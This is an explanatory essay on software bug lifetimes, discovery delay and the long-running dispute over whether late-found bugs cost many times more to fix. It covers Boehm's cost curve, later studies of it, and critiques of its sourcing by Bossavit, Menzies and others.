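# How long software bugs stay hidden, and whether finding them late costs more

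## The life of a software bug and the costs it can cause

A software bug, or defect, is a mistake in a program that can make it behave wrongly. The effects range from a misspelled word on a screen to repeated crashes. Developers catch many bugs within days of writing them, but others remain in working software for years before anyone notices. Software engineers have long taught that bugs found late are very expensive, though critics have disputed the figures behind this claim. Much of the disagreement is about what to count as the cost of a bug and when to start measuring the time it takes to find one.

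### One bug, stage by stage

A hypothetical mail-order firm writes its own invoicing program. Sales tax is 8 percent, and the firm has to round the tax on each order to the nearest cent. A developer writes a line of code that drops any fraction of a cent instead. At the time, all the firm's prices are in whole dollars, and 8 percent of a whole number of dollars is always a whole number of cents, so every invoice is correct. Months later, the firm starts selling a book at $19.99. The tax on it is $1.5992, which should round to $1.60, but the program charges $1.59.

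| Day | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Written | The developer records the faulty line |
| 3 | Merged | A colleague accepts the change into the shared code |
| 30 | Released | The firm starts to send invoices with the new version |
| 200 | First triggered | The first order for the $19.99 book goes out a cent short |
| 500 | Noticed | An accountant sees that the tax collected falls short of the tax owed |
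| 510 | Diagnosed | A developer traces the shortfall to the faulty line |
| 512 | Fixed | The corrected line goes into the shared code and into use |

A few terms help explain the first two rows of the table. A commit is a recorded change to the code, stored with its author and date. Researchers can use these records years later to work out when a bug was introduced. Developers usually prepare their commits on a branch, which is a separate line of work, and then open a pull request. The glossary of GitHub, a website where developers keep and share code, defines pull requests as proposed changes that a user submits and a project's collaborators accept or reject. Accepting a pull request is called merging it. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task, edits a code base, runs tools and submits the change, often as a pull request. The stages in the table are the same whether a person or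 an agent wrote the faulty line.

Two intervals matter most. Discovery delay is the time from the change that introduced a bug until someone notices the bug, here 500 days. Bug lifetime is the time from the same change until the fix, here 512 days. The two are close only because the firm fixed the bug quickly. If the accountant's report had waited in a queue for a year, the discovery delay would still be 500 days, but the lifetime would be 877.

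Most studies measure a bug's lifetime, from introduction to fix, because the code's history dates the fix, while the moment when somebody first noticed the bug often goes unrecorded. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023), for instance, measures the time between the commit that contributed the bug and the commit that contributed the fix. Where researchers can separate the time before detection from the time between detection and repair, the wait for repair turns out to be substantial. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source programs, feeding them huge numbers of semi-random inputs until something breaks. The median time was 5 days from introduction to detection and 5.3 days from detection to repair.

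Part of the delay before discovery may be time when a given check could not have found the bug. The invoicing bug harmed nobody for its first 200 days, and checking the firm's actual invoices could not have revealed it. For the next 300 days it produced wrong invoices that such a check could have caught. In *SyzRetrospector*, Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian (2024) made a similar distinction for Syzbot, a Google system that continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). They rebuilt old versions of Syzbot and the kernel to find the first day on which Syzbot could have caught each bug. On average, that day came 331 days into the 405 days before discovery. The paper gives this figure for both a pilot of 20 bugs and its full sample of 559. One memory leak dated from August 2014, in a file system that Syzbot could not test until developers added support for it in September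 2020. Syzbot found the leak 57 days later. Users of that file system had been exposed to the leak throughout those six years, so a bug that a testing tool cannot reach may still do damage.

### Why a bug can run unnoticed

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, uses separate terms for a mistake and its effects. A fault is the cause, in this case the line that drops fractions. An error is the wrong state it produces inside the system, such as a stored tax of $1.59. A failure occurs when the error reaches the people or programs that rely on the system, as when the invoice goes out. A fault is dormant while it produces no error, and an undetected error is latent. Many errors never become failures, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

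A bug can stay hidden because its trigger is rare. Avižienis and colleagues held that most faults left in large, complex software appear only under intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests, which seldom occur and are hard to recreate. Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, looked for such conditions in 119 bug reports from users of Eclipse plugins, OpenOffice and the content manager Nuxeo. They judged that 70 percent of the bugs would have been extremely hard to catch before release, most often because there were too many combinations to test. In one OpenOffice bug, text in brackets vanished when a user changed a paragraph to bold italics, but only if the paragraph was in the Verdana font. Yet of the 70 hard-to-catch bugs whose reports gave enough detail, 54 took three user actions or fewer once the program was in the right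 state. Testers had not reproduced that state because it depended on a particular file, plugin or operating system that they did not have or did not think of.

A bug can also fail constantly and go unnoticed because its output looks right. Of the 83 hard-to-catch bugs in the same study, 25 crashed the program, 14 produced an error message, and 44 were silent, meaning that a user who didn't know the correct result would notice nothing wrong. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes the same split in software for training neural networks, where a silent bug may produce a wrong gradient, the quantity used to adjust the network at each training step, without any error message.

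The Vancouver Stock Exchange had a real bug similar to the invoicing example. In January 1982 the exchange started a new share index at 1,000 points. Its software recalculated the index about 3,000 times a day, each time cutting the result off after three decimal places instead of rounding it. Each cut removed less than a thousandth of a point, but together they removed about 25 points a month. The index closed at 524.811 on a Friday in November 1983, and the exchange corrected it to 1098.892 over the weekend. The bug was triggered often, but a falling index looks much like a weak market, and the bug ran for 22 months.

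Automated tests can miss silent bugs because whoever writes the test may share the mistaken assumption behind the code. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system that was built on language models and had 4,286 automated tests. In one failure, a function looked for a file in three places, found it in none, and fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. The tests passed throughout because their sample files followed the same wrong layout that the code assumed. The 22 failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and people found roughly 70 percent of them by reading the output. This evidence comes from one system, described by the person who runs it, but tests in other systems can miss bugs for the same reason.

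*FailureAtlas* (2026), a classification of failures in services that run language models, argues that bug trackers under-represent silent failures because monitoring software watches for crashes and error codes. Bursey and colleagues describe a silent bug in the kernel, a mismatch in its handling of USB devices that had existed since February 2015. Its only effect was that certain requests failed. In May 2021 a developer added a check that printed a warning when the mismatch occurred, and Syzbot reported the bug two days later.

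### Phases of a project

Textbooks divide a software project into phases: requirements (deciding what the program must do), design (deciding how its parts fit together), code, test, and operation, when people use the program for real work. The rule about rounding to the nearest cent is a requirement. The developer broke it while coding, the testers missed the mistake because they tried only whole-dollar prices, and the accountant found it in operation. Barry Boehm's cost-of-change curve, the best-known evidence on late bugs, plots the relative cost of a fix against the phase in which someone finds the bug.

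The phase in which a bug is found does not show how long it has existed. In a project that spends two years on a release, a bug found in testing may already be a year old, while a team that merges and releases every day can have a bug in operation an hour after a developer wrote it. Evidence sorted by phase therefore cannot show the effect of an extra month of delay, and data in days cannot confirm or refute a claim about phases without further assumptions. Avižienis and colleagues used only two phases, development and use, and counted every later modification as development, which fits software that keeps changing.

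### Three kinds of cost

Repair effort is the time people spend diagnosing, correcting and checking one bug. If the invoicing bug took five hours, nearly all of them spent tracing the missing cents, then nobody was working on it for most of the 12 days between notice and fix. Real records show the same gap. Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied 6,946 fixed Linux kernel bugs that Syzbot had reported, and the median fix changed five lines. For the bugs with a complete timeline, an average of 51 percent of the time between first crash and confirmed fix passed before anyone posted a first attempt at a repair. Another 35 percent passed after the fix was in, while Syzbot confirmed that the crash had stopped. Elapsed days are therefore a poor measure of effort, although they are much easier to collect. They do partly reflect difficulty, since the median wait was 55 days when the fix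 lay outside the directory where the crash occurred, compared with 33 days for the rest.

A developer's time sheet doesn't record the harm a bug does while hidden, and often somebody else pays for that harm. If the firm sold 40 copies of the book a day for 300 days, it sent out 12,000 wrong invoices and collected $120 too little in tax. The accountant's work on amended tax returns would cost much more. In a bank's interest calculations, the same faulty line might do damage in the millions, and the correction would still be one line. Avižienis and colleagues rank failures by comparing their harm with the benefit of correct service. In minor failures the two are of similar size, while in catastrophic ones the harm is greater by orders of magnitude.

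Looking for bugs also costs money, whether or not any turn up. The firm could have paid a tester to try a thousand odd prices, or built a second program to recompute the tax on every invoice. The cost varies enormously with the kind of bug. Bai and colleagues describe discovering one more kernel bug as nearly free, because fuzzing runs unattended, but closing one more as expensive and slow. Discovery is nearly free for bugs that crash the kernel or trigger one of its built-in checks, but finding a silent bug requires someone to know the right answer first.

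People who argue about whether late bugs cost more are often counting different costs. Suppose a tester had tried $19.99 on day 10, and the repair had taken five hours, the same as on day 510. The delay would not have increased the repair effort, but finding the bug late would still have been more expensive because of the 12,000 invoices it affected.

### Mean and median

Data on bugs are heavily skewed, so the mean and median can differ widely. If five bugs are discovered after 1, 2, 4, 10 and 483 days, the mean delay (the sum divided by the number of bugs) is 100 days, while the median (the middle value) is 4 days. The median is the better guide to a typical bug, since none of the five hid for close to 100 days. For total exposure, the mean is more useful because harm builds up over all the days on which bugs are active, and one bug accounts for 483 of the 500 days in this example.

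*Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) finds that earlier studies commonly show developers fixing a large number of bugs within a week, while most of the others last much longer, up to months or years. In Bai and colleagues' kernel data, the median time from first crash to fix was 35 days and the mean was 138. About 13 percent of the bugs took more than a year to fix, and the slowest took seven and a half years.

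Skew makes a study's results sensitive to when the study ends. If researchers had stopped observing the five imaginary bugs after one year, they would have missed the one that lasted 483 days. This kind of gap in the data is called right-censoring. The mean of the remaining four is about 4 days instead of 100, while the median falls only from 4 days to 3.

### The dispute over cost

The standard textbook view since Boehm published his curve in 1976 is that a bug costs more the later someone finds it, up to 100 times as much. Critics argue that the evidence for so steep a rise is old, thin and partly untraceable, and too weak to justify the confidence with which people repeat the claim. The two sides disagree on four questions: whether repair effort rises with delay, what a hidden bug costs besides its repair, how long bugs stay hidden, and whether AI, which now both writes code and searches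 it for bugs, changes the answers.

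## The case that late-found bugs cost many times more

Supporters of the standard view hold that a project can avoid nearly all the cost of correcting early mistakes by catching them before detailed coding starts. A poster from Construx (2023), software writer Steve McConnell's consulting company, puts the saving at 90 to 99 percent, compared with correcting them during system test or after release. McConnell's *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001) gives the same range as a rule of thumb, with an early mistake costing 10 to 100 times as much to remove late as near the point where it was made. The highest published ratio he knew of was 50 to 200, from a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio, for requirements mistakes that reached users.

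### How one mistake spreads

The argument is that later work depends on earlier work. A few large decisions about requirements determine much of a project's design, which determines much of the code, the tests and the manual. "A small mistake in upstream work can affect large amounts of downstream work," McConnell wrote. To correct one sentence in a requirements specification, a team may have to change hundreds of lines of code in many parts of the program, dozens of test cases and many pages of the user manual. Robert Glass, another writer on software practice, called the point "really just common sense" in 2002, as quoted in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016).

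A 1970s paper on missile-defense software, *Software Requirements: Are They Really a Problem?*, gives an example. A requirement that the system identify false radar returns with any of five characteristics might be implemented across twelve subroutines. If the requirement listed the wrong characteristics, a developer who learned of this after coding would have to check all twelve.

Boehm (1983), who worked at the American defense contractor TRW, added to the argument about spreading in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*. He held that teams make most of their errors before they write any code, at least on large projects. A team that leaves all its checking to the test phase therefore finds those errors when a great deal already depends on them. In one command-and-control project, he listed 24 types of design error in the handling of tapes and no coding errors. For computation,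 he listed 8 types of error from design and 20 from coding. The design errors tended to lie where the code met something else, such as the database, a device or a user, and a mistake there is likely to affect work on both sides.

Large projects also make changes harder on purpose. Boehm explained that a design document is easy to alter until it passes a formal review. After that, representatives of every party involved must approve each change, and someone must keep a record of it. On a small project, an up-to-date notebook and an informal agreement may be enough. This procedure probably accounts for some of the extra cost of a late correction on a large system, whatever the size of the correction.

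Mistakes can also spread within a single phase. McConnell described a team that believes it is 30 days from shipping and has no time to write a proper printing module, so it attaches printing to the code that draws the screen. Three months later the product still hasn't shipped, early users want better printing, and the two functions are so entangled that separating them is slow and risky. The more code the team has built on the shortcut, the harder it is to undo, so delay can add to the cost even within one phase.

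McConnell concluded that mistakes found late also cost more in iterative projects, which build and release software in small steps, because their code and tests depend on requirements too. He granted that frequent releases help, because users see a mistake before much work depends on it. A 2002 report by Elssamadisy and Schalliol fits his view. It describes a three-year project with 50 people and 500,000 lines of code that used Extreme Programming, a method with short cycles and little upfront design. Rework became increasingly expensive as the system grew. The report is anecdotal, and its exact figures are not available.

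### A wrong requirement, caught early and late

Suppose the mail-order firm's requirements had called for 8 percent sales tax on every order, although the law bases the rate on the customer's address. The hours in this table are made up, but McConnell and Boehm mention most of the tasks.

| Task | Hours if a reviewer catches it in the requirements | Hours if a customer catches it after a year of operation |
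|---|---|---|
| Correct the requirement | 1 | 1 |
| Redesign the order database to hold a rate for each address | 0 | 8 |
| Change the code for invoices, refunds and monthly reports | 0 | 24 |
| Rewrite the tests and run them again | 0 | 20 |
| Update the manual and retrain the staff | 0 | 12 |
| Convert a year of stored orders | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 1 | 80 |

The ratio is 80 to 1, although none of the late tasks is unusual. Because the early figure is so small, a slight change in it changes the ratio a lot. If the firm needed two hours instead of one to agree on the right wording, the totals would be 2 and 81 hours, and the ratio would drop to about 40 to 1. The table leaves out the time reviewers spend reading correct requirements, which a firm has to pay for if it wants to catch the faulty one.

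The rounding bug described earlier would not produce a ratio like this. Nothing else in the program depended on the line that dropped fractions of a cent, so the fix was still one line on day 512. The ratio also depends on the size of the firm's system. If the firm had one short program, with no manual and no stored orders to convert, fixing the tax requirement late might take five hours, and the ratio would be 5 to 1.

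### Boehm's chart

The best-known version of Boehm's curve appeared in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The horizontal axis shows six phases: requirements, design, code, development test, acceptance test (the customer's check before taking delivery) and operation. The vertical axis shows the relative cost of a correction, with the cheapest early correction near 1.

The vertical scale is logarithmic. *Programming During RE*, a set of lecture slides (Berry, 2022), redraws the chart with marks at 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On such a scale, the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100, so a straight line means that the cost multiplies by the same factor at every step. Going from 1 to 100 in five steps takes a factor of about 2.5, which gives costs of roughly 1, 2.5, 6, 16, 40 and 100. Menzies and colleagues read one widely copied version of the chart as a 40-fold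 rise by acceptance testing, which is close to this calculation.

The steep line is based on four sets of data from large projects. Michael Fagan's came from IBM (1976), Boehm's from TRW (1976), Daly's from the telephone company GTE (1977), and Stephenson's from Safeguard, an anti-missile system at Bell Labs (1976). In the section *How Much Architecting Is Enough?* of his chapter in *Making Software* (O'Reilly, 2010), Boehm wrote that the studies "rather consistently" showed that a change after delivery cost about 100 times as much as one in the requirements phase. The best argument for the curve is that four organizations with different products arrived at similar ratios. This agreement is hard to check because the individual data points are unavailable, and Menzies and colleagues could not tell whether Daly and Boehm had counted working time or total expense. The label "median" beside "TRW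 survey" on the 1983 chart suggests that some of TRW's data came from asking people.

Fagan's work at IBM also tested the advice that follows from the curve, which is to look for mistakes early. Boehm called it a fairly well-controlled study. Inspections, in which colleagues read through work to find errors, saved 23 percent of programmers' time in the coding phase, after subtracting the time spent on the inspections, and cut errors in operation by 38 percent. Boehm also cited TRW, where an automatic checker compared the design specifications of up to 186 modules and found more than 50 significant inconsistencies for less than $30 of computer time.

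The chart has a second line, for smaller software projects, which Boehm credited to a 1980 study of his. It rises only to about 5, or about 38 percent per phase if the rise is even. O'Reilly's *Is the Cost of Change Really Low?*, a chapter of *Questioning Extreme Programming*, says that most readers miss this line. The hundredfold figure is much better remembered. Berry's slides describe a cost increase of two orders of magnitude "over many application areas." They follow Boehm's chart with one by Steve Schach on a linear scale, where the relative cost rises from 1 for requirements to 10 for code, 30 for integration and 200 for maintenance.

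### Later studies

Menzies and colleagues measured 171 projects, and their results contradicted the standard view. They also looked for earlier evidence from real projects and found the four sources behind Boehm's chart and five later ones. Three of the later five draw on the records or costs of software projects.

The largest of these is a 1998 report by Willis and colleagues on Hughes Aircraft, which tabulates the effort needed to fix more than 66,000 defects by the phases in which developers introduced and removed them. McConnell concluded from it that the average requirements defect took 10 times as much effort to correct in system testing as in requirements analysis. This is good evidence of a substantial rise for requirements defects, the type for which the argument about spreading is strongest, but it doesn't establish a general law. Menzies and colleagues, working from a partly illegible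 copy of the tables, thought they showed that the effort need not grow exponentially or rise at every phase.

According to Menzies and colleagues, Baziuk's 1995 paper *BNR/NORTEL*, on quality improvement at a maker of telephone equipment, reported an exponential increase in the cost of patching software in the field compared with fixing it in system test. That comparison covers only the last part of Boehm's chart. Menzies and colleagues also cite a 2002 study by Westland, who fitted regression lines to the cost of fixing localization errors, which are mistakes in adapting software for another country or language. Westland found an exponential relation between the cost of fixing errors and the overall cost of the project, but this was a single case study of one specialized kind of work.

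The widest range of ratios comes from a NASA paper, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (2004). Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the cost of fixing a requirements error grows in large systems that combine hardware and software. An article from the tool vendor iSYSTEM, *How much do embedded systems development errors actually cost?*, reproduces the results.

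| Phase | Spacecraft, from the cost of each phase | Aircraft, from hardware errors | Communications satellite, from a computer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 8 | 3–4 | 4 |
| Build | 16 | 13–16 | 7 |
| Test | 21 | 61–78 | 28 |
| Operations | 29 | 157–186 | 1,615 |

For the spacecraft, Stecklein and colleagues derived the cost of a correction from the total cost of each phase of the finished project. The resulting cost factor rises in fairly even steps instead of multiplying. The aircraft figures come from a twenty-year development project and cover only hardware errors. For the satellite, the team fed cost estimates into a model, and the very large last figure partly reflects the difficulty of repairing anything in orbit. The study is therefore relevant to someone building a satellite, but its columns do not include the hours programmers spent on individual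 software bugs.

Other support comes from reports by people in industry. Shull and colleagues held a series of online workshops on defects and published the results in 2002. Participants from Toshiba and IBM said that fixing a defect in a large project cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, after delivery as it did early on, but they did not provide the data behind these figures. Reifer's 2007 study of 19 organizations with the top rating in CMMI, a scheme for grading how well an organization manages its processes, also found an exponential increase, apparently from survey answers. O'Reilly's *Phase 2*, an account of a survey of design and coding faults, describes its organization's internal cost data as consistent with Boehm. Experienced people at several large companies evidently believed that the curve matched what they had seen. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent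 measurements would be, since most of them had probably seen Boehm's chart by then.

### What makes the curve steep or flat

Boehm later stated the claim more cautiously. In 1987 he had put it at the top of a list of findings about software. When he and Victor Basili updated the list in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), they wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design. They gave two reasons for adding "often". For small, noncritical systems the ratio was closer to 5 to 1, so a team could build them less formally, by continuous prototyping, while still trying to get things right early. Good architecture, meaning the division of a system into parts and the rules for how they connect, could also reduce the ratio considerably, even in large critical systems.

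Shull and colleagues reported figures from NASA's Johnson Space Center that are consistent with the exception for noncritical problems. For certain classes of noncritical defect, a fix took an average of 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late in one.

In the same list, Boehm and Basili estimated that projects spend 40 to 50 percent of their effort on avoidable rework, and that about 20 percent of defects cause about 80 percent of it. On those figures, the average defect in that 20 percent causes 16 times as much rework as the average defect in the rest. They named two major sources of avoidable rework: hasty requirements, and design that considers only the normal case, which forces a team to break up its architecture later to handle unusual ones. Late discovery could therefore add a lot of work to a project even if most of its bugs were no harder to fix late than early.

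Their example of good architecture was CCPDS-R, a missile-defense system with a million lines of code, which Walker Royce described in a 1998 book. Its design confined most fixes to small, self-contained modules. Menzies and colleagues, citing Royce, report that design changes took about twice the effort of changes to the code or tests, and that the cost of a fix rose only slowly during coding and testing. Boehm's explanation was that the developers had dealt with the riskiest architectural questions first. A single project cannot prove this, but CCPDS-R was large and critical, the type of project for which the steep line predicts the largest increases in cost.

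By 2010 the slope of the cost curve had become central to an argument about how to organize programming. Kent Beck, a pioneer of Extreme Programming, had written that the method is possible with a flat curve but not with a steep one. If changes stay cheap, a team can postpone decisions and build only what it needs now. In *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?*, another section of the *Making Software* chapter, Boehm accepted Beck's framing and asked what could flatten the curve.

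Boehm's answer was early work on architecture, and he tried to calculate how much of it was worth doing. His original cost model, COCOMO, predicted the effort a project would need but had no factor for how thorough its architecture was. As he explained in *Using What We Can Learn from Cost-to-Fix Data*, he and his colleagues added one to the second version, COCOMO II, which they had calibrated on 161 projects. Boehm and Basili reported that most of the effort saved by better architecture, better risk management and more mature processes came from reducing avoidable rework.

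Boehm used the model to look for a "sweet spot," the amount of architecture work that minimizes the total time a project spends on architecture and rework. *So How Much Architecting Is Enough?* describes this sweet spot for projects of 10,000, 100,000 and 10 million lines. More architecture work takes longer but reduces rework. A small program has little rework to prevent, so a long design phase may take more time than the late fixes it avoids.

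## The case that the steep cost curve is unsupported

Laurent Bossavit, a software developer who has worked for the French government, argues that the studies people cite for the steep cost curve are untraceable, misquoted or full of invented numbers. Kent Beck and, more recently, the agile trainer Mike Cohn argue instead that better tools and habits have made late changes far cheaper than they were in the 1970s. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because Cohn accepts that Boehm was right about his own time, while Bossavit doubts that anyone ever had good evidence.

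### The Pressman ratios

Bossavit used to believe in the curve. He cited it to persuade programmers to write tests first and work in pairs, and he once defended it in a long argument on an online forum. He said on episode 226 of the podcast *Ruby Rogues* that he later returned to the forum and apologized to his opponent. By then he had written *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, a book about well-known claims in the profession for which he could find no evidence, or much weaker evidence than people thought.

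One of these claims comes from Roger Pressman's textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach*, first published in 1982. Pressman wrote that a mistake that costs 1 unit to correct during design will cost 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing, and between 60 and 100 after release. He said the figures came from actual cost data on large projects, and cited "Implementing Software Inspections," a set of 1981 course notes from the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. In *Degrees of intellectual dishonesty* (2016), posted under his screen name, Morendil, Bossavit complained that training course notes are not published research, and that Pressman repeated the claim in edition after edition without finding a better source. A reader who owned the first edition told him that it gave the last figure as 67, but neither of them knew why it had become a range.

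The institute was real. It had an address on Wilshire Boulevard in Los Angeles and was operating by 1967, and a staff member said it taught courses to managers and computer professionals. IBM had renamed it by 1982. Bossavit could not find the project data behind the course notes. That data can't be newer than 1981 and may be much older.

Hillel Wayne, who teaches mathematical methods for checking software designs, went further in "I ****ing hate Science" (2021). He wrote that the IBM study doesn't exist and that, as far as anybody knows, the chart based on it is completely made up. He is right that nobody should cite a study by the institute, since Pressman never mentioned one. But calling the numbers invented is too strong, because an instructor at IBM could have taken them from real projects.

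### How the figures changed in retelling

Some writers cited Pressman's figures carefully. A 1995 article on early defect detection cited the course notes and added that Pressman had summarized them, so readers could tell where the information came from. Joe Marasco's *What Is the Cost of a Requirement Error* (2007) was less careful, crediting the costs to "Roger S. Pressman and Robert B. Grady" without naming any work by either. A 2010 paper from Microsoft repeated his wording and the vague reference. Bossavit treats a copied mistake like this as a sign that the later writer probably never read the original source.

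Other writers left out Pressman, which made the figures look like IBM research. In 2008 Mukesh Soni, citing the institute, reported that an error found after release cost up to 100 times more than one found during maintenance. This makes no sense, because maintenance follows release. A 2014 conference paper credited a ratio of 200 to 1 to researchers at the institute in 2009, decades after IBM had dropped the name. Its reference leads to an IBM white paper that took the figure from Boehm and Papaccio's 1988 article, and both men worked at TRW.

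Pressman changed sources in his seventh edition (2010) and began quoting average costs in dollars, such as $977 to correct one defect. Bossavit had already traced these numbers. Some dated from before 1977, and the consulting firm Cigital had made up another. The underlying study had combined every kind of change to the software, so it could not show what bug fixes cost.

The reader with the first edition, a former engineer at the British computer maker ICL, defended Pressman. He said he had once owned reports from IBM and others that measured the cost of defects, and that their figures were within an order of magnitude of the textbook's. Bossavit answered that he would gladly read them, and that Pressman should have cited them. The engineer also argued that bugs in production are obviously more expensive once the costs to users and the support team are added to the cost of the fix. That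 may well be true, but Pressman's ratios are for the cost of correcting an error, which doesn't include harm to users.

### The inverted chart

Many authors cite a 1999 conference presentation by Robert Grady, a retired Hewlett-Packard engineer, beneath a bar chart in which the cost of correcting a requirements mistake rises with each phase. Bossavit also looked up this presentation, and reported in *Diseased disciplines* that Grady's own chart had different axes.

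| | Chart that others print | Chart that Grady drew |
|---|---|---|
| Held constant | The mistake dates from requirements | Someone finds the mistake after release |
| Varies from bar to bar | The phase in which someone finds it | The phase in which someone made it |
| Shape | Later discovery costs more | Earlier mistakes cost more |

The two charts disagree less than they appear to. Each of Grady's bars compares the cost of a fix after release with the cost of one soon after the mistake, so he too was claiming that delay is expensive, especially for specification mistakes. But his chart doesn't cover specification mistakes found during coding or testing, which are most of what the other chart shows.

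The data behind Grady's bars are a bigger problem. In a 1989 article in the *Hewlett-Packard Journal*, he admitted that his study had not accurately recorded how long engineers took to fix defects, so he used averages from several other studies instead. Bossavit presumes that the 1999 slides summarize the same work, since Grady had left the company by then. If so, people who cite Grady as independent confirmation of the earlier studies are partly citing those studies again.

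### Following the references

Menzies and colleagues searched the literature for the origin of the claim and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book or his related papers. They also checked a table in the NASA paper by Stecklein and colleagues, which opens by calling it well known that errors cost more to fix as a project matures. The table lists nine sources as studies of software error costs, separately from the NASA team's own estimates. Only Boehm's book contains data from real projects. Four of the other entries are fictitious examples, and one is a pen-and-paper exercise. One extrapolates from the number of defects in a single project, one gives no source for its figures, and one is missing from the bibliography. The entries that start from a cost of 1 give ratios from 37 to 1,000 for a requirements mistake found in testing.

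Graham Lee had copied a table of relative costs, labelled "hard data," from Steve McConnell's *Code Complete* into a book of his own. Reading Bossavit worried him, so he tried to rebuild the table from McConnell's references and reported the results in *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development*. He could not find one of the books. A report on Hughes Aircraft gave only budget overruns, of 6 percent in 1987 and 3 percent in 1990. Another article cited studies at GTE, TRW and IBM as confirmed by later work, but that work was Boehm and Papaccio's paper, which used figures from the same three companies. A book by Boehm and Richard Turner discussed the cost of changes in general, many of which are unrelated to bugs.

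Lee did find real data in the 1998 Hughes Aircraft report. He used it to build a table like McConnell's, which he said looked "like a mountain range." In almost every row, a fix in system test cost more than a fix in maintenance. Even these data are hard to interpret. Lee thought the report grouped bugs by the phases in which they were detected and fixed, while Menzies and colleagues thought it grouped them by the phases in which they were introduced and fixed. If Menzies and colleagues are right, bugs introduced and fixed during functional test took 2 days each, while bugs introduced and fixed during requirements analysis took 0.36 days each. Delay would then not explain part of the rise on a chart of cost by phase.

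### Who believes it

Menzies and colleagues also asked programmers and researchers whether they agreed that requirements errors cost the most to fix in production and the least early in development. Sixteen professional programmers, recruited online and screened with a short test, gave a median of 5 on a five-point scale. The statement was the most popular of the 11 software "laws" in the survey. Thirty researchers who had helped select papers for two leading conferences in 2014 and 2015 gave it a median of 4. They gave the same median to a broader statement that errors of any kind cost more to fix the longer they remain in a system. Those who disagreed about requirements errors mostly said that the effect depends on how a team works and how adaptable its architecture is.

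The samples are too small to measure opinion across the profession, but they suggest that the belief was still common among specialists almost 40 years after Boehm's first chart. Construx still claims on its poster that studies have "proven" that it pays to remove defects early. The belief probably persists more because of personal experience than because of textbooks. Menzies and colleagues cite a survey of 564 Microsoft developers, whose strong opinions about programming came mainly from what they had seen at work. People easily remember a painful bug in production, but few record the late bugs that took ten minutes to fix.

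### What a lost source can show

None of this shows that the curve is wrong. Olwen Morgan wrote on a mailing list for safety engineers, in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book* (2018), that "Not true and not proven are not synonymous." She added that a lack of proof is to be expected because controlled trials in software are difficult and expensive, and that anyone who dismisses a study ought to document its flaws. Bossavit replies to such critics that nobody can prove leprechauns don't exist either, and that people who make a claim should be able to produce the evidence. He is right about the burden of proof, but a manager who has to set a budget for reviews now still needs some estimate.

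Peter Ladkin, writing in the same discussion, agreed that the claim is unproven, but he thought a rough number was better than none and tried to supply one. He reasoned, much as McConnell had, that one change in requirements multiplies as it passes through design, code and tests. Assuming the multiplier is about the same at each step, he asked what it should be. He mentioned Boehm's value of 4.6 and other people's value of 10, and he thought 1 was unlikely.

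Any error in the guessed multiplier also compounds over Ladkin's three steps. A multiplier of 4.6 turns one change into 97, while a multiplier of 2 gives 8 and a multiplier of 10 gives 1,000. His reasoning makes some increase plausible for mistakes in requirements, but a manager can't use it to tell whether to expect a factor of 8 or 1,000.

Les Chambers, another safety engineer on the list, defended the curve on practical grounds. Engineers sometimes have to ask for millions to check a system when the only return they can promise is that nothing bad will happen, and he thought they needed deeply held beliefs to win that argument. But if people could be hurt, that danger is a better reason to pay for the checks than a doubtful ratio. An engineer who relies on the ratio may lose the argument when someone looks it up.

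Bossavit's own position is more moderate than his reputation. He told the Ruby Rogues podcast that delay makes some bugs much more expensive, such as a mistaken assumption about architecture that is found six months later, after programmers have copied it into 20 places. He objects to extending this to all bugs and all projects. *The Economics of Software Quality* repeatedly denies that the cost of a fix depends on when the defect is found. A reviewer of the book for the programmers' association ACCU made a similar distinction to Bossavit's and could accept this claim for coding errors but not for design errors.

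### Hard bugs and late bugs

Wayne tentatively concluded that late bugs do cost more, but he found no study that settled the question. Three of the better papers had conflicting results and used different definitions of a defect. Some research counts even a misspelled word. He relied instead on indirect evidence, such as Dewayne Perry's analysis of bugs that took six days or more to fix. These included features that interfered with each other and systems that were too slow overall. Wayne reasoned that teams can catch such problems more easily in requirements and design than in code. He warned that he had not vetted the papers, and that conclusions of this kind are about 30 percent research and 70 percent opinion.

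Wayne's argument is about which bugs are expensive and doesn't address whether the same bug would have been cheaper to fix earlier. A commenter on *Diseased disciplines* explained that bugs in complicated code stay hidden longer and are also harder to fix, so late bugs can cost more on average even if waiting doesn't raise the cost of fixing any of them.

Suppose a program has 100 simple bugs that take 1 hour each to fix and 100 complicated ones that take 10 hours each, no matter when they are found. Testers find 90 of the simple bugs and 40 of the complicated ones before release, and users find the rest. The average fix takes 3.8 hours before release and 8.7 hours afterward. A chart of these averages would show the time per fix more than doubling, although no bug became harder to fix.

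### The claim that good practice flattens the curve

Beck did not dispute Boehm's data. In the first edition of *Extreme Programming Explained*, as quoted by DZone, he wrote that "under certain circumstances" a team could flatten the exponential rise in the cost of change. *Cost Of Change* (2022), a short note on the book, lists three things he thought a team needed: a simple design with no extra parts, automated tests, and plenty of practice changing the design. A simple design leaves less to change, tests quickly show whether a change broke something, and practice keeps programmers from being afraid to touch old code.

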